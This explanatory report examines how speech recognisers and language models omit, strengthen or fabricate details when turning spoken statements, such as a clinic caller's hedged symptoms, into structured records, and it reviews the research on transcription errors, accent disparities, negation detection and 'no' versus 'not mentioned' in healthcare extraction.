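# How language models distort spoken statements when they turn them into structured records

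## From a spoken statement to a completed form

Large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues, now fill in forms from what people say aloud. For example, a patient describes a symptom on the telephone, and the clinic's computer receives a few fixed entries, such as yes or no, a date, or one option from a list. A form has much less room than speech for doubt, exceptions or a mention of who saw something happen, so a model that fills one in usually drops or changes part of what the person said. The staff or software that act on the entries may never receive the original words.

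### The chain from speech to decision

The chain begins with a *statement*, which is what a person says in their own words, before any processing. It produces a *record*, the completed set of fields that an organisation stores and later uses. A *field* is one slot in the record, with a fixed type or a list of permitted values. The *schema* defines the record's fields, their types and their permitted values.

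*FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) describes the steps from speech to completed form for a voice agent, a program that holds a spoken conversation. The agent is being piloted by telephone with Hindi-speaking mothers in rural Maharashtra. Once the caller stops speaking, a speech-to-text model turns the audio into a transcript, with some misheard words. A language model then reads the latest reply along with the conversation so far and picks out a value for every field the caller has just answered. This step is called *extraction*, which means filling a schema's fields from free text or speech. Ordinary rule-based code checks the values (a phone number needs ten digits, for example), stores those that pass and chooses the next question, which a second language model puts into natural Hindi. Some questions depend on earlier answers. The agent asks about gestational age only if the caller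 has said that she is pregnant, so one wrong value early on can lead to the wrong questions for the rest of the call.

The completed record is then used to make decisions. Dalmia and colleagues point out that administrators treat enrolment records as their source of truth for allocating resources. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin et al., 2026) describes Polaris, Hippocratic AI's telephone system, whose finished records are used for appointment booking and follow-up. Polaris extracts answers twice. The first pass runs during the call and uses only a short stretch of conversation around the current question. The second runs after the call on the whole transcript, so it can recover an answer the patient gave before the question came up or detect conflicting answers. A final step picks a value from the two sets of candidates or marks the field as unresolved.

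Health services have taken up such chains quickly. The National Health Service is "increasingly using" software that listens to consultations, according to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft turned nurses' dictation into chart entries for three partner hospitals. The British firm Wavenet offers general practices an "AI Receptionist" that answers calls, asks triage questions and enters the answers for staff to review (Telecompaper, *Wavenet launches new AI Receptionist for GP practices*). *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (Landymore, 2026) reports that some British patients skip the doctor because, they say, an AI receptionist cannot understand them.

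### An invented caller

Suppose that someone rings a clinic and tells its voice agent:

> I don't think I've passed out, but my wife says I went blank, maybe twice. No chest pain, well, not today. My brother had a heart thing at forty. It only happens when I wear my work harness.

The clinic's form has four fields: loss of consciousness (yes or no), chest pain (yes or no), family history (yes or no) and trigger (exertion, standing, none or other). In this simplified example, software reads the completed record and offers a same-day appointment if either of the first two fields contains "yes", and a routine one otherwise.

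Much of this statement consists of *qualifiers*, the parts that limit a claim. "I don't think" and "maybe" are *hedges*, words that weaken the speaker's commitment to a claim. "Not today" limits the denial of chest pain to one day, "my wife says" gives a source, and the mention of the harness sets a condition.

A perfect transcription system would output the four sentences word for word. A summary selects and rephrases, so it can lose information, but it is still prose and could read "unsure whether he lost consciousness; wife reports possibly two blank spells; only in work harness". Extraction differs from both because the model has to choose among values that somebody fixed before the call began.

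NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* distinguishes between producing transcripts, generating summaries, linking terms to clinical codes, populating health records and suggesting actions such as referrals. A product's functions affect how it is regulated. On 29 July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) confirmed that some products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review will not be regulated as medical devices. It does regulate products intended to support diagnosis, treatment or automated clinical actions. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objected that even the first group does more than transcribe, since these tools use generative AI to identify, interpret and prioritise what is said. This is hard to dispute for extraction, because putting "a heart thing" under family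 history requires interpreting it.

### The form as a mathematical object

Mukherjee and colleagues give a definition that fits nearly any form. A form with *n* questions is a list of pairs

F = {(q₁, τ₁), (q₂, τ₂), …, (qₙ, τₙ)}

where qₖ is the k-th question and τₖ is its type, the set of answers that the field permits. A record is a list y = (y₁, y₂, …, yₙ) in which every entry satisfies

yₖ ∈ τₖ ∪ {⊥}

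The symbol ⊥ means "not filled". Extraction is then a function that takes a conversation, a sequence of utterances, and returns such a list.

The clinic's form has n = 4 fields. The first three have type {yes, no} and the fourth has type {exertion, standing, none, other}. If every field can also be ⊥, the form has 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 135 possible records. Otherwise it has 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32. Every call to the clinic must be turned into one of these records.

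The value ⊥ has to cover more than one situation. The simplest is *silence*, where the statement contains nothing about the field. But a caller may also have discussed the matter at length without settling it, or may not know the answer. Dalmia and colleagues distinguish some of these cases in FormBharo. If a value is missing, the agent asks again. If the caller declines an optional question or does not know the answer, the model sets a skip flag and the agent moves on. The pregnancy question cannot be skipped, and the agent ends the call after a few failed attempts.

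### How a model returns a record

Developers usually ask for the record as JSON, a text format of named keys and values that other software can read. They write the schema in a companion notation and send it to the model along with the transcript. The clinic's second field could look like this, with "null" standing in for ⊥:

```
"chest_pain": {"type": ["boolean", "null"]}
```

Instructions alone can get a model to follow such a schema, but the large providers also offer to enforce it through *constrained decoding*. *ExtractBench* (2026) explains that the provider compiles the schema into a grammar, which limits the tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may produce at each step. In an invented example, the schema does not allow "null" for the chest pain field. After writing the key, the model assigns 60% probability to continuations like "not today", 30% to "false" and 10% to "true".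 The grammar rules out the first group. "False" then has three quarters of the remaining probability, so the model will most likely write a plain no.

A model can mark a field "not filled" only if the developer adds that value. OpenAI's guide *Structured Outputs* tells developers to mark every field as required and to permit "null" where they want a field to be optional. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lets developers leave fields optional but sets limits per request: 24 optional fields, and 16 fields that accept more than one type, such as text or null. Each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar that constrains the model's output. For developers who reach the limits, one of the company's suggestions is to make fields required where possible, which gives them a technical reason to remove the value that lets a model leave a question open. A form with four fields is far below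 these limits. The hospital charts that Corbeil and colleagues worked with have hundreds to thousands of rows, though their software first narrows these to the most likely candidates for each passage of dictation.

Enforcing a format guarantees that a record has the right structure, but not that its contents are true. OpenAI warns developers that the output "can still contain mistakes". *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "American country music artist", which passes every format check even though the source supports only "country music artist". Across the 21 models tested, value accuracy was well below format compliance.

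Enforcement can also lower accuracy, and the size of the drop depends heavily on the model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a drop of 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B, both small models. In *ExtractBench*, which uses large and deeply nested schemas, the providers' enforced modes cut the share of valid outputs from 51% to 37%, partly because those modes do not support every schema. A four-field form should avoid this drop in valid outputs.

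Leaving out the "not filled" value does clearer damage. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested thirteen models on questions that nobody could answer from the input, varying only the format of the reply. One question asked how people had reacted to a social-media post, but the input gave only its counts of 12,400 likes and 870 replies, without the replies' text. When answering in prose, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of forty trials. When the schema required a sentiment field and gave no way to decline, it invented one in all forty. With an "insufficient evidence" option in every field, GPT-5.5 invented none, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still invented reactions in 90% of trials, and the nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did so in 60% to 100%.

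In a second test, Usman used support tickets from untranscribed telephone calls. GPT-5.5 filled in the customer's mood in all 20 cases, but in the free-text field for a customer quotation it wrote that no quote was available. A closed list has no room for such a disclaimer, which is a problem for a clinic whose form consists of closed lists. However, the experiment's inputs contained either no evidence or, in the control condition, a full transcript, from which all four commercial models filled every field correctly. The harness caller falls between these extremes, with real but inconclusive evidence on two fields. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released newer models since Usman's tests in July 2026.

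### Filling the form naively

Suppose now that the clinic's schema has no "null", and that the model takes the nearest permitted value each time.

| Field | Value | Words in the statement | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of consciousness | no | "I don't think I've passed out, but my wife says I went blank, maybe twice" | Strengthening (a doubtful denial became a flat one); omission (the wife's report) |
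| Chest pain | no | "No chest pain, well, not today" | Strengthening (a denial for one day became a general one) |
| Family history | yes | "My brother had a heart thing at forty" | Strengthening (a vague remark became a definite history); omission (the relative and his age) |
| Trigger | exertion | "It only happens when I wear my work harness" | Fabrication (the caller never mentioned exertion); omission (the harness) |

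The software finds no "yes" in the first two fields and offers a routine appointment.

*Omission* means that the record lacks something the speaker said. *Fabrication* means that the record contains something the statement does not support. *Strengthening* means recording a claim as more certain or more general than the speaker made it. A strengthened claim implies the original, but the original does not imply it. For example, if a patient says "no chest pain today" and the record reads "no chest pain", the claim has been strengthened, because "no chest pain" implies "no chest pain today" but not the reverse.

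Models usually strengthen a statement by omitting a qualifier, and this deserves its own name because it is easy to miss. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu, 2025) proposes measuring omission as the share of key concepts in an interview that are absent from the structured version, and addition as the share of concepts in the structured version that appear in neither the interview nor its source document. Such measures detect the missing harness and the invented exertion, but not the strengthening in the chest pain field, because the concept "chest pain" appears in both the spoken statement and the completed form.

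A record is *faithful* if the statement supports everything in it, and *complete* if it contains everything in the statement that matters for the record's purpose. A record can be faithful without being complete. Changing the trigger field from "exertion" to "other" makes the field faithful but still leaves out the harness, and a record with ⊥ in every field is faithful but useless. Changing loss of consciousness to "yes" because of the wife's report wouldn't help either, since it would record her "maybe" as a certainty. Completeness also depends on who will use the record, since the harness matters to a doctor looking for a cause but not to a clerk sending a bill. This schema doesn't allow a complete record for the doctor, because none of the 135 possible records includes the harness.

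These words do not always mean the same thing in published scores. Singh and colleagues measure faithfulness by the overlap in wording between an extracted value and the correct one, so a value can score well while adding something the source does not support.

### Precision, recall and kappa

To score a record, researchers compare it with *reference labels*, which are values usually set by a human. *Precision* is the share of the record's filled fields that match the reference labels. *Recall* is the share of the reference record's values that the extracted record also contains. Say a nurse listens to the harness caller, leaves the first two fields blank, and enters "yes" for family history and "other" for the trigger. The naive record has four filled fields and one matches, so its precision is 25%. It contains one of the nurse's two values, so its recall is 50%.

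Human labellers disagree as well, and some of their agreement is luck. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. When Corbeil and colleagues had two expert annotators label the same sample of nurse dictations, the two agreed 86.8% of the time with a kappa of 0.634, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 64% agreement. Two automated judges that Usman used agreed more often, 93% of the time, and yet their kappa was slightly lower, at 0.61. Chance agreement there works out at about 82%, as happens when most of the items deserve the same label.

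## What speech recognition loses first

The clinic's form was wrong even though the extraction model had the caller's exact words. Many deployed systems have only a speech recogniser's transcript, which often doesn't show which words are wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that many apparent "reasoning errors" in calls with patients are input errors. Their examples include a misheard medicine, a wrong digit in a vital sign, a bystander's voice mistaken for the patient's, and a partly cut-off reply.

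### Word error rate

Researchers usually score a recogniser by its *word error rate* (WER). They line up its transcript with one that a human made and compute

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of words the recogniser replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the human transcript.

Word error rate (WER) weights every word equally. A recogniser that drops one "not" from a hundred words has a WER of only 1%, but the sentence now means the opposite. The harness caller's statement has 38 words, so each mistake adds about 2.6%, whether or not it changes the meaning. Losing the "my" from "my work harness" does no harm, but turning "forty" into "fourteen" puts his brother's heart trouble in childhood, and turning "don't" into "do" produces "I do think I've passed out".

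Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, tested how well word error rate (WER) tracks clinical harm. Two clinicians compared 298 patient utterances with their machine transcripts and judged whether someone who read only the transcript would have understood the patient's condition differently. The utterances came from 21 calls after cataract surgery, which Google's Chirp transcribed, and 21 mock GP consultations, which Deepgram's Nova-3 transcribed. WER and the other standard measures correlated poorly with the clinicians' ratings. Measures that compare meaning did somewhat better than those that count words, but none was reliable.

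Two clinicians rated most of the errors harmless, though they agreed with each other in only 79% of cases (κ = 0.54). The researchers kept only utterances with at least one transcription difference, and the average word error rate among them was about 50%, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often speech recognition distorts what a patient meant.

### Names and technical terms

Speech recognisers make more mistakes on the words that carry the most information. Wei and Zhao (2026), in *KeyASRBench*, measured this with a *keyword error rate*, the number of key phrases missing from a transcript or wrongly added to it, divided by the number of times speakers said key phrases. They ran seven systems on ten hours of Chinese and English speech, mostly podcasts and technical discussions. The overall error rates were between 5% and 13%, but the keyword error rates were between 14% and 34%.

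Wei and Zhao chose many of these clips because some of the systems made mistakes on them. On a separate half-hour of audio, chosen without looking at any system's output, the keyword error rate was still 11% to 27%. A low overall error rate doesn't guarantee that names are transcribed correctly. Among clips with less than 2% overall error, the systems' keyword error rates were 3.6% to 7.9%. On Chinese speech, two of the systems differed by only 0.04 percentage points on the usual measure but by 14.62 points on key phrases.

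*MedWER* (Behling, 2026) proposes a medical version that counts errors only on a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. It would catch a swapped drug in a transcript that is otherwise 95% correct. But neither measure is designed to catch a lost "not", "maybe" or "today", because both ignore ordinary words.

### Differences between speakers

An average error rate also doesn't show how accuracy differs between groups of speakers. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched 2,141 snippets from each group by the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length. The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. If a WER above 50% makes a transcript unusable, 23% of the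 transcripts for Black speakers were unusable, compared with 1.6% for white speakers.

The gap was about as large on 206 short phrases that both groups had spoken in identical words. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the systems had trouble with pronunciation and rhythm rather than vocabulary or grammar. The white speakers all lived in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so regional accents may explain part of the gap. The researchers excluded snippets of fewer than five words, which leaves out the one-word answers, like "no", that a telephone form depends on.

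Newer systems still show the disparity. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues tested nine open-weight recognisers on recordings of Americans of different ethnicities reading the same sentences. Black speakers had the highest WER on all nine. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had a WER of 8.45% for Black speakers and 2.79% for white speakers. That gap is smaller in percentage points than the one in 2020, but the ratio is larger, about three to one instead of two to one. Speech read aloud is easier to transcribe than conversation, so the two studies are not directly comparable.

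Conversational speech is still hard to transcribe, at least for older and smaller systems. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026), five such systems had word error rates between 28.5% and 56.4% on conversational African American English. All five did worse when speakers left out a form of "to be", as in "he a pastor", so grammar seems to contribute to the accuracy gap between dialects. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026), which covers both commercial and open systems, found that accuracy varied sharply across six English accents.

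Further training considerably improves speech recognition for people with impaired speech. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026) reports a character error rate of 7.81% after further training of a public recogniser, compared with 15.26% for the official baseline. The training removed the largest share of errors for the speakers who were hardest to understand. Giving general audio models extra context helped much less in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026), which studied dysarthria, a weakness or poor control of the speech muscles. With context, the model Voxtral-Small corrected some words but made as many new mistakes.

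### Invented text during pauses

Recognisers can also produce fluent sentences that nobody spoke. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through OpenAI's recogniser Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. The 437 speakers were answering interview questions, and some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Because the invented text usually changed from one run to the next, the researchers looked for recordings whose two transcripts differed and checked them by hand. This method misses invented text that was the same both times.

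The study found that Whisper invented text in 1.4% of the recordings. Of the 312 affected transcripts, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence, made-up names or false health conditions. One speaker recalled insisting that there was nothing wrong with him, and Whisper added, "And I said, you know, you got quite a handicap." If a language model used this transcript to fill in a disability field, even an exact quotation would support the wrong answer.

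Pauses seem to be part of the cause. Recordings with a larger share of non-speech were more likely to yield invented text. For speakers with aphasia, the non-speech share averaged 41% and the rate of invented text was 1.7%, compared with 15% and 1.2% for the others.

In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 recordings for which Whisper had invented text, and it did so again for only 12. They found no invented text when they ran the same recordings through systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But choosing recordings on which Whisper had failed favoured its competitors, and later tests contradict the conclusion. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of files that contained only noise, and FunASR did so for 29.3%.

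Whisper invents text even more often when the audio contains no speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of 86.88% for the large-v3 version and cut it to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activity, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. A simpler remedy, from *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), is to list the most common invented phrases so that software can delete them. The list can catch "Thank you for watching!", which Whisper added to a story about Cinderella, but not a plausible invention such as a remark about a handicap.

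Accents make the problem worse. On Indian-accented English, Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3 added 9.62 words for every hundred spoken, while five newer recognisers built around language models stayed below 3.1. Most of the additions were repetitions or function words, but some changed the meaning, as when "Perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" became "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". Inserting silence into the audio raised a smaller Whisper model's word error rate more than fourfold for African-accented speakers but barely changed it for Canadians.

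### Hesitation and self-correction

Many recognisers deliberately leave out "um", repeated words and false starts to make the text easier to read, and researchers often ignore them in scoring. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues removed fillers and hesitation marks before computing WER because the five systems they tested handled them differently. Under such a rule, deleting every "um" does not raise a recogniser's WER.

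When a transcript is used to fill in a form, however, a hesitation may be evidence of how sure the speaker is. The harness caller denies chest pain, then limits the denial to today: "No chest pain, well, not today." A tidied transcript might read "No chest pain today". This keeps his final claim but omits the correction that would lead an attentive nurse to ask about other days.

Whether tidying counts as an error depends on the purpose of the transcript. *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) tested recognisers on stuttered speech, scoring them once against the exact sounds and once against the words the speaker intended, and a different NVIDIA model scored best on each measure.

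A recogniser meant for verbatim transcription can still miss many disfluencies. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026), one such system, CrisperWhisper, correctly transcribed 93% of thirteen speakers' "um"s and "uh"s, but only 30% to 56% of their disfluencies that involved whole words.

### Tone, and models that take audio directly

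Even a verbatim transcript leaves out tone of voice and background sound. Some newer models take audio as input instead. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tested 28 of these models in September 2026 on 183 scenarios. Nearly all the scenarios kept the caller's words fixed and changed only the sound, in a way that changed the correct action. In one, noise covers the name of a drug, and the agent should ask the caller to repeat it. In another, a medical monitor beeps behind a customer who is agreeing to have the supply disconnected.

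For comparison with audio models, Mangla built a pipeline in which a language model read Whisper's transcripts. The transcripts lost 35 of 36 second voices and 11 of 13 background sounds. When the sound meant that the caller needed protection, the pipeline still carried out the routine request in 58% of cases, compared with 41% for the audio models. Mangla tested whether the sound changed each system's actions more than it changed the pipeline's. Only 11 of the 23 systems that Mangla could also run on text passed.

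Most errors occurred after the systems had detected the sound. All four leading systems identified the beeping monitor, yet three scheduled the disconnection and none applied the hold that the rules require. After recognising acute alarm in a voice, these systems followed the words alone in 6% of cases, compared with 52% for quieter states such as confusion or resignation.

Mangla's exact rates are uncertain because most of the voices were synthetic and an AI judge that often disagreed with human listeners approved most of the clips. Two other experiments had similar results. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) found that when the words and the voice conflicted, six audio models followed the words 78% of the time. In the model it examined most closely, information about the speaker's identity was still present where the audio entered the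 language model. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) likewise found that every model it studied encoded speaking style in its first stage, though some made little use of it later.

Accuracy also varies by accent in models that take audio directly. According to *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of spoken questions correctly for speakers with a General American accent and 88.1% for those with a Mandarin accent. Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live had a gap of 4.8 points.

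### What patients found in their NHS records

Patients in England have noticed errors made by AI scribes, the tools that transcribe and summarise consultations. The patient watchdog Healthwatch England collected 44 patient stories and commissioned a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults for its report *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). One patient, a healthcare professional, spotted a misdiagnosis in a summary and eventually got it corrected. Another, who has a communication disability, read notes that did not match what they had meant to say. A third found a clinic letter more accurate than some earlier ones.

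*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes further cases from the watchdog's warning. A test result of "null demyelination" lost its "null", so the patient learned of nerve damage that the test had not found. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another of a similar name, and another recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

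Volunteered stories can't show how common such errors are, and Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians writing their own notes. The stories also don't show which step failed. A drug with a similar name suggests mishearing, but either the recogniser or the summarising model could have dropped "null" or wrongly added Prozac. In the poll, 69% of adults said they would feel more comfortable if the clinician clearly committed to checking the scribe's output.

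### Would a perfect transcript be enough?

Better speech recognition would prevent swapped drugs and invented sentences, and training on impaired speech brings large gains. But better recognition would not prevent the errors that language models make after transcription. Every error in the harness caller's form arose from a perfect transcript, and Usman's models invented reactions from written input.

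Mangla's experiment also tests the claim directly, since 23 of the systems handled the same calls both as audio and as an exact transcript. They wrongly carried out routine requests 12 percentage points more often with the transcript than with the audio.

The steps after speech recognition seem to matter a great deal, judging by Hippocratic AI's own figures. Mukherjee and colleagues report the same 7.3% error rate in medical speech recognition for their main model alone and for the full Polaris system, which adds more than thirty supervising models. But the error rate in filling forms was 15.0% for the main model and 0.5% for the full system. Some of that improvement may come from asking callers to clarify, which corrects recognition errors without improving the recogniser.

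A written description can restore some of the tone missing from a transcript. When Mangla added a description of the caller's delivery to the prompt, a text-only model acted correctly in 76% of emotional calls where the scenario stated no rule. No audio model exceeded 57% without such a description. The descriptions came from the scenarios' specifications, so software that had to infer them from a real voice would probably do worse.

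## Negation, and the difference between no and not mentioned

Even with a perfect transcript, a model has to work out what each "no" applies to. A *negation cue* is a word or phrase that signals denial, such as "no", "denies" or "without", and its *scope* is the part of the sentence it applies to. In "no fever, but my chest hurts", the cue is "no" and the scope is "fever". If the model extends the scope to the chest pain, the record loses a real symptom, and if it misses the cue, the record gains a fever that the speaker denied having.

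Researchers worked on this problem long before large language models existed. Doctors write down what they have ruled out as well as what they have found, so a plain word search for "pneumonia" in hospital notes also returns patients who don't have it.

### Finding negation with rules

*A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001) introduced NegEx, a short program that does not analyze grammar. Other software first marks the findings and diseases in a sentence. NegEx then looks for negation phrases and marks a finding as absent if at most five words separate it from one, in either direction. It also has a list of phrases that only look like negation, such as "gram-negative", which describes a type of bacteria, and "not ruled out", which means a disease is still possible.

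In "extremities showed no cyanosis, clubbing, or edema", NegEx correctly marks cyanosis (blue skin) and edema (swelling) as absent because both are close enough to the word "no". The same rule fails on another of the paper's examples, "The chest X-ray showed no infiltrates and EKG revealed sinus tachycardia". Only four words separate "no" from "sinus tachycardia" (a fast heartbeat), so a five-word window would mark it as absent too.

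Chapman and colleagues tested NegEx on 1,000 sentences from discharge summaries, the reports that hospitals write when a patient leaves. NegEx identified 77.8% of the findings that physicians had labelled absent, and 84.5% of the findings it marked as absent were correct. An older program, which negated everything from the negating phrase to the end of the sentence, identified more of the absent findings (88.3%), but only 68.4% of those it marked as absent were correct. Three phrases, "no", "without" and "no evidence of", accounted for 82% of NegEx's correct results. When the negating word was "not", which is common in speech, only 58% of NegEx's results were correct.

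Chapman, Chu and Dowling (2007), in *ConText*, extended the method to two further questions: when the condition occurred and who had it. ConText starts by assuming that every condition is affirmed, recent and the patient's own. Trigger words change these values. "Denies" makes a condition negated, "if" makes it hypothetical and "father" assigns it to someone else. A trigger's scope normally runs to the end of the sentence, but a termination term such as "but" can close it earlier. ConText processes "She denies headache but complains of dizziness" as follows:

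1. Other software marks "headache" and "dizziness" as conditions, and ConText gives both the default values.
2. ConText finds the trigger "denies" and opens a scope that runs to the end of the sentence.
3. It finds "but" inside that scope and closes the scope there.
4. It changes "headache" to negated and leaves "dizziness" as affirmed, recent and the patient's own.

Some cues come after the condition, as in "viral infection is ruled out", and ConText searches backwards from these. The example is from *ContextD*, which adapts ConText to Dutch.

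ConText reached 97% recall and 97% precision for negation on 90 emergency department reports, which contained 1,620 mentions of a condition, almost half of them negated. It was weaker at identifying past conditions, finding 67% of those a physician had labelled historical, and it found only four of the eight conditions that belonged to someone other than the patient. ConText is still widely used, and *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit* (2024) found no clear evidence that statistical methods outperform it.

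### Six ways to mention a condition

Negation is one value of a broader label, *assertion status*, which records how a text presents a medical condition. The standard set of values comes from the 2010 i2b2/VA challenge, a competition for software that processes clinical text, and has six members: present, absent, possible, hypothetical, conditional and associated with someone else.

Kocaman, Gul and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Negation Detection*, tested several systems on the challenge's test set in March 2025. They used the *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

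F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For each class, the table gives an example from the challenge data, the number of test cases, and the scores of two language models. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Llama 3.1 8B is a much smaller open-weight model that Kocaman and colleagues trained further on the challenge's training data.

| Class | Example | Cases | GPT-4o | Trained Llama 8B |
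|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | "the patient became hypoxic" | 8,622 | 0.937 | 0.976 |
| Absent | "There was no evidence of diarrhea" | 2,594 | 0.891 | 0.975 |
| Possible | "likely embolic from carotid artery" | 652 | 0.692 | 0.759 |
| Hypothetical | "every four hours p.r.n. pain" (a painkiller to take if needed) | 445 | 0.677 | 0.911 |
| Conditional | "short of breath with one flight of stairs" | 148 | – | – |
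| Someone else | "Mother suffer MI in her 50's" (a heart attack) | 131 | 0.805 | 0.943 |

Both models did best on conditions that were plainly present. Even the trained model had difficulty with "possible". The systems that attempted "conditional" also had difficulty with it, and the best of them scored 0.599. According to the paper's table caption, conditional cases counted as hypothetical for the two language models. However, these models received exactly 148 fewer cases than the full test set contains, which suggests that the researchers left the conditional cases out.

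The comparison favours the trained model in several ways. Kocaman and colleagues work for John Snow Labs, which sells clinical text software, including models of this kind. Their model was trained on the same collection of notes, while GPT-4o was not. The data licence also forbids sending the notes to a cloud service, so GPT-4o received versions with the medical terms altered. Even so, NegEx, then 24 years old, scored 0.897 on absent conditions, slightly above GPT-4o. That score seems to cover only the 76% of absent conditions that the NegEx software matched.

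Newer models do well on a narrower task. Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, gave three 2026 models ten worked examples and told them to delete the negated passages from 1,200 radiology reports. They checked whether the models handled twelve alert words, such as "fracture" and "tumor", correctly. GPT-5.3 Chat had an F1 score of 0.974, Google's Gemma 4 scored 0.957 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus scored 0.950. Much smaller models that the researchers trained on 4,200 hand-labelled reports did slightly better, at 0.982 to 0.985.

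Weng and colleagues also found that some models had trouble with shorthand such as "(–) Metastasis". GPT-5.3 Chat caught 98.8% of negations in ordinary sentences and 97.2% in shorthand, while Gemma 4 caught 97.4% and 81.5%. Radiology reports are more formulaic than speech, so these scores probably overstate how well the same models would do on a telephone call.

Most of the harness caller's qualifiers fit one of the six classes. His brother's "heart thing" counts as someone else's condition, and spells that occur only in a work harness count as conditional. But no class covers a denial that holds for only one day. The classes also apply only to conditions the text mentions, whereas a form has a field for chest pain whether or not anyone brings it up.

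### Denial and silence

A caller who says "no chest pain" has denied a symptom, but if nobody mentions chest pain, the clinic doesn't know whether the caller has it. A nurse who sees "not mentioned" in the record can ask about it, but a nurse who sees "no" has little reason to. A model that turns silence into "no" therefore fabricates a denial. Turning a denial into "not mentioned" is an omission, which is usually less dangerous.

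Many studies can't detect when a model confuses "no" with "not mentioned" because their reference labels don't separate the two. In *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes*, de Jesus, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) labelled a condition absent whenever a patient's notes didn't mention it. They acknowledge that a missing mention doesn't prove the patient didn't have the condition. But under their labels, a model that writes "no" for everything the notes leave out gets full marks on those fields. Weng and colleagues put "no evidence of" a finding in the same category as a finding the radiologist couldn't assess, for example because the patient had moved during the scan. This suits their purpose, since neither should set off an alert, but a doctor deciding whether to repeat the scan would need to know which it was.

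Human labellers also have trouble with missing information. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* (Yoshihara, Maeda and colleagues, 2026), three physicians labelled notes from Japanese clinics. When a note gave no temperature, they applied different definitions of fever, and their agreement on that field was barely better than chance (κ ≈ 0.02) until they settled on a common rule.

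### Three prompts and two models

*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) examined how consistently models distinguish "no" from "not mentioned". The schema had 17 fields about a hospital stay, such as whether the patient had gone into shock, had a kidney injury or lived alone. Each field accepted "yes", "no" or "not documented". Murin wrote three prompts for it. One explained the task in prose, one told the model to find evidence in the note before choosing a value, and one was a questionnaire.

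Murin had two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano, fill in the fields for the same 1,500 discharge summaries with each prompt, using settings that remove random variation. Murin then computed Cohen's kappa for every pair of prompts on every field and took the median. To see how much of the disagreement was between "no" and "not documented", Murin merged the two answers and recomputed the kappas.

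| What changed | Median kappa with three values | Median kappa after merging |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt, with GPT-5.4 nano | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| The prompt, with GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| The model, with the same prompt | 0.32 to 0.43 | 0.68 to 0.70 |

The larger model was no more consistent than the smaller one with three values, but it was clearly more consistent after merging. Switching models while keeping the prompt changed the answers far more than rewording the prompt did.

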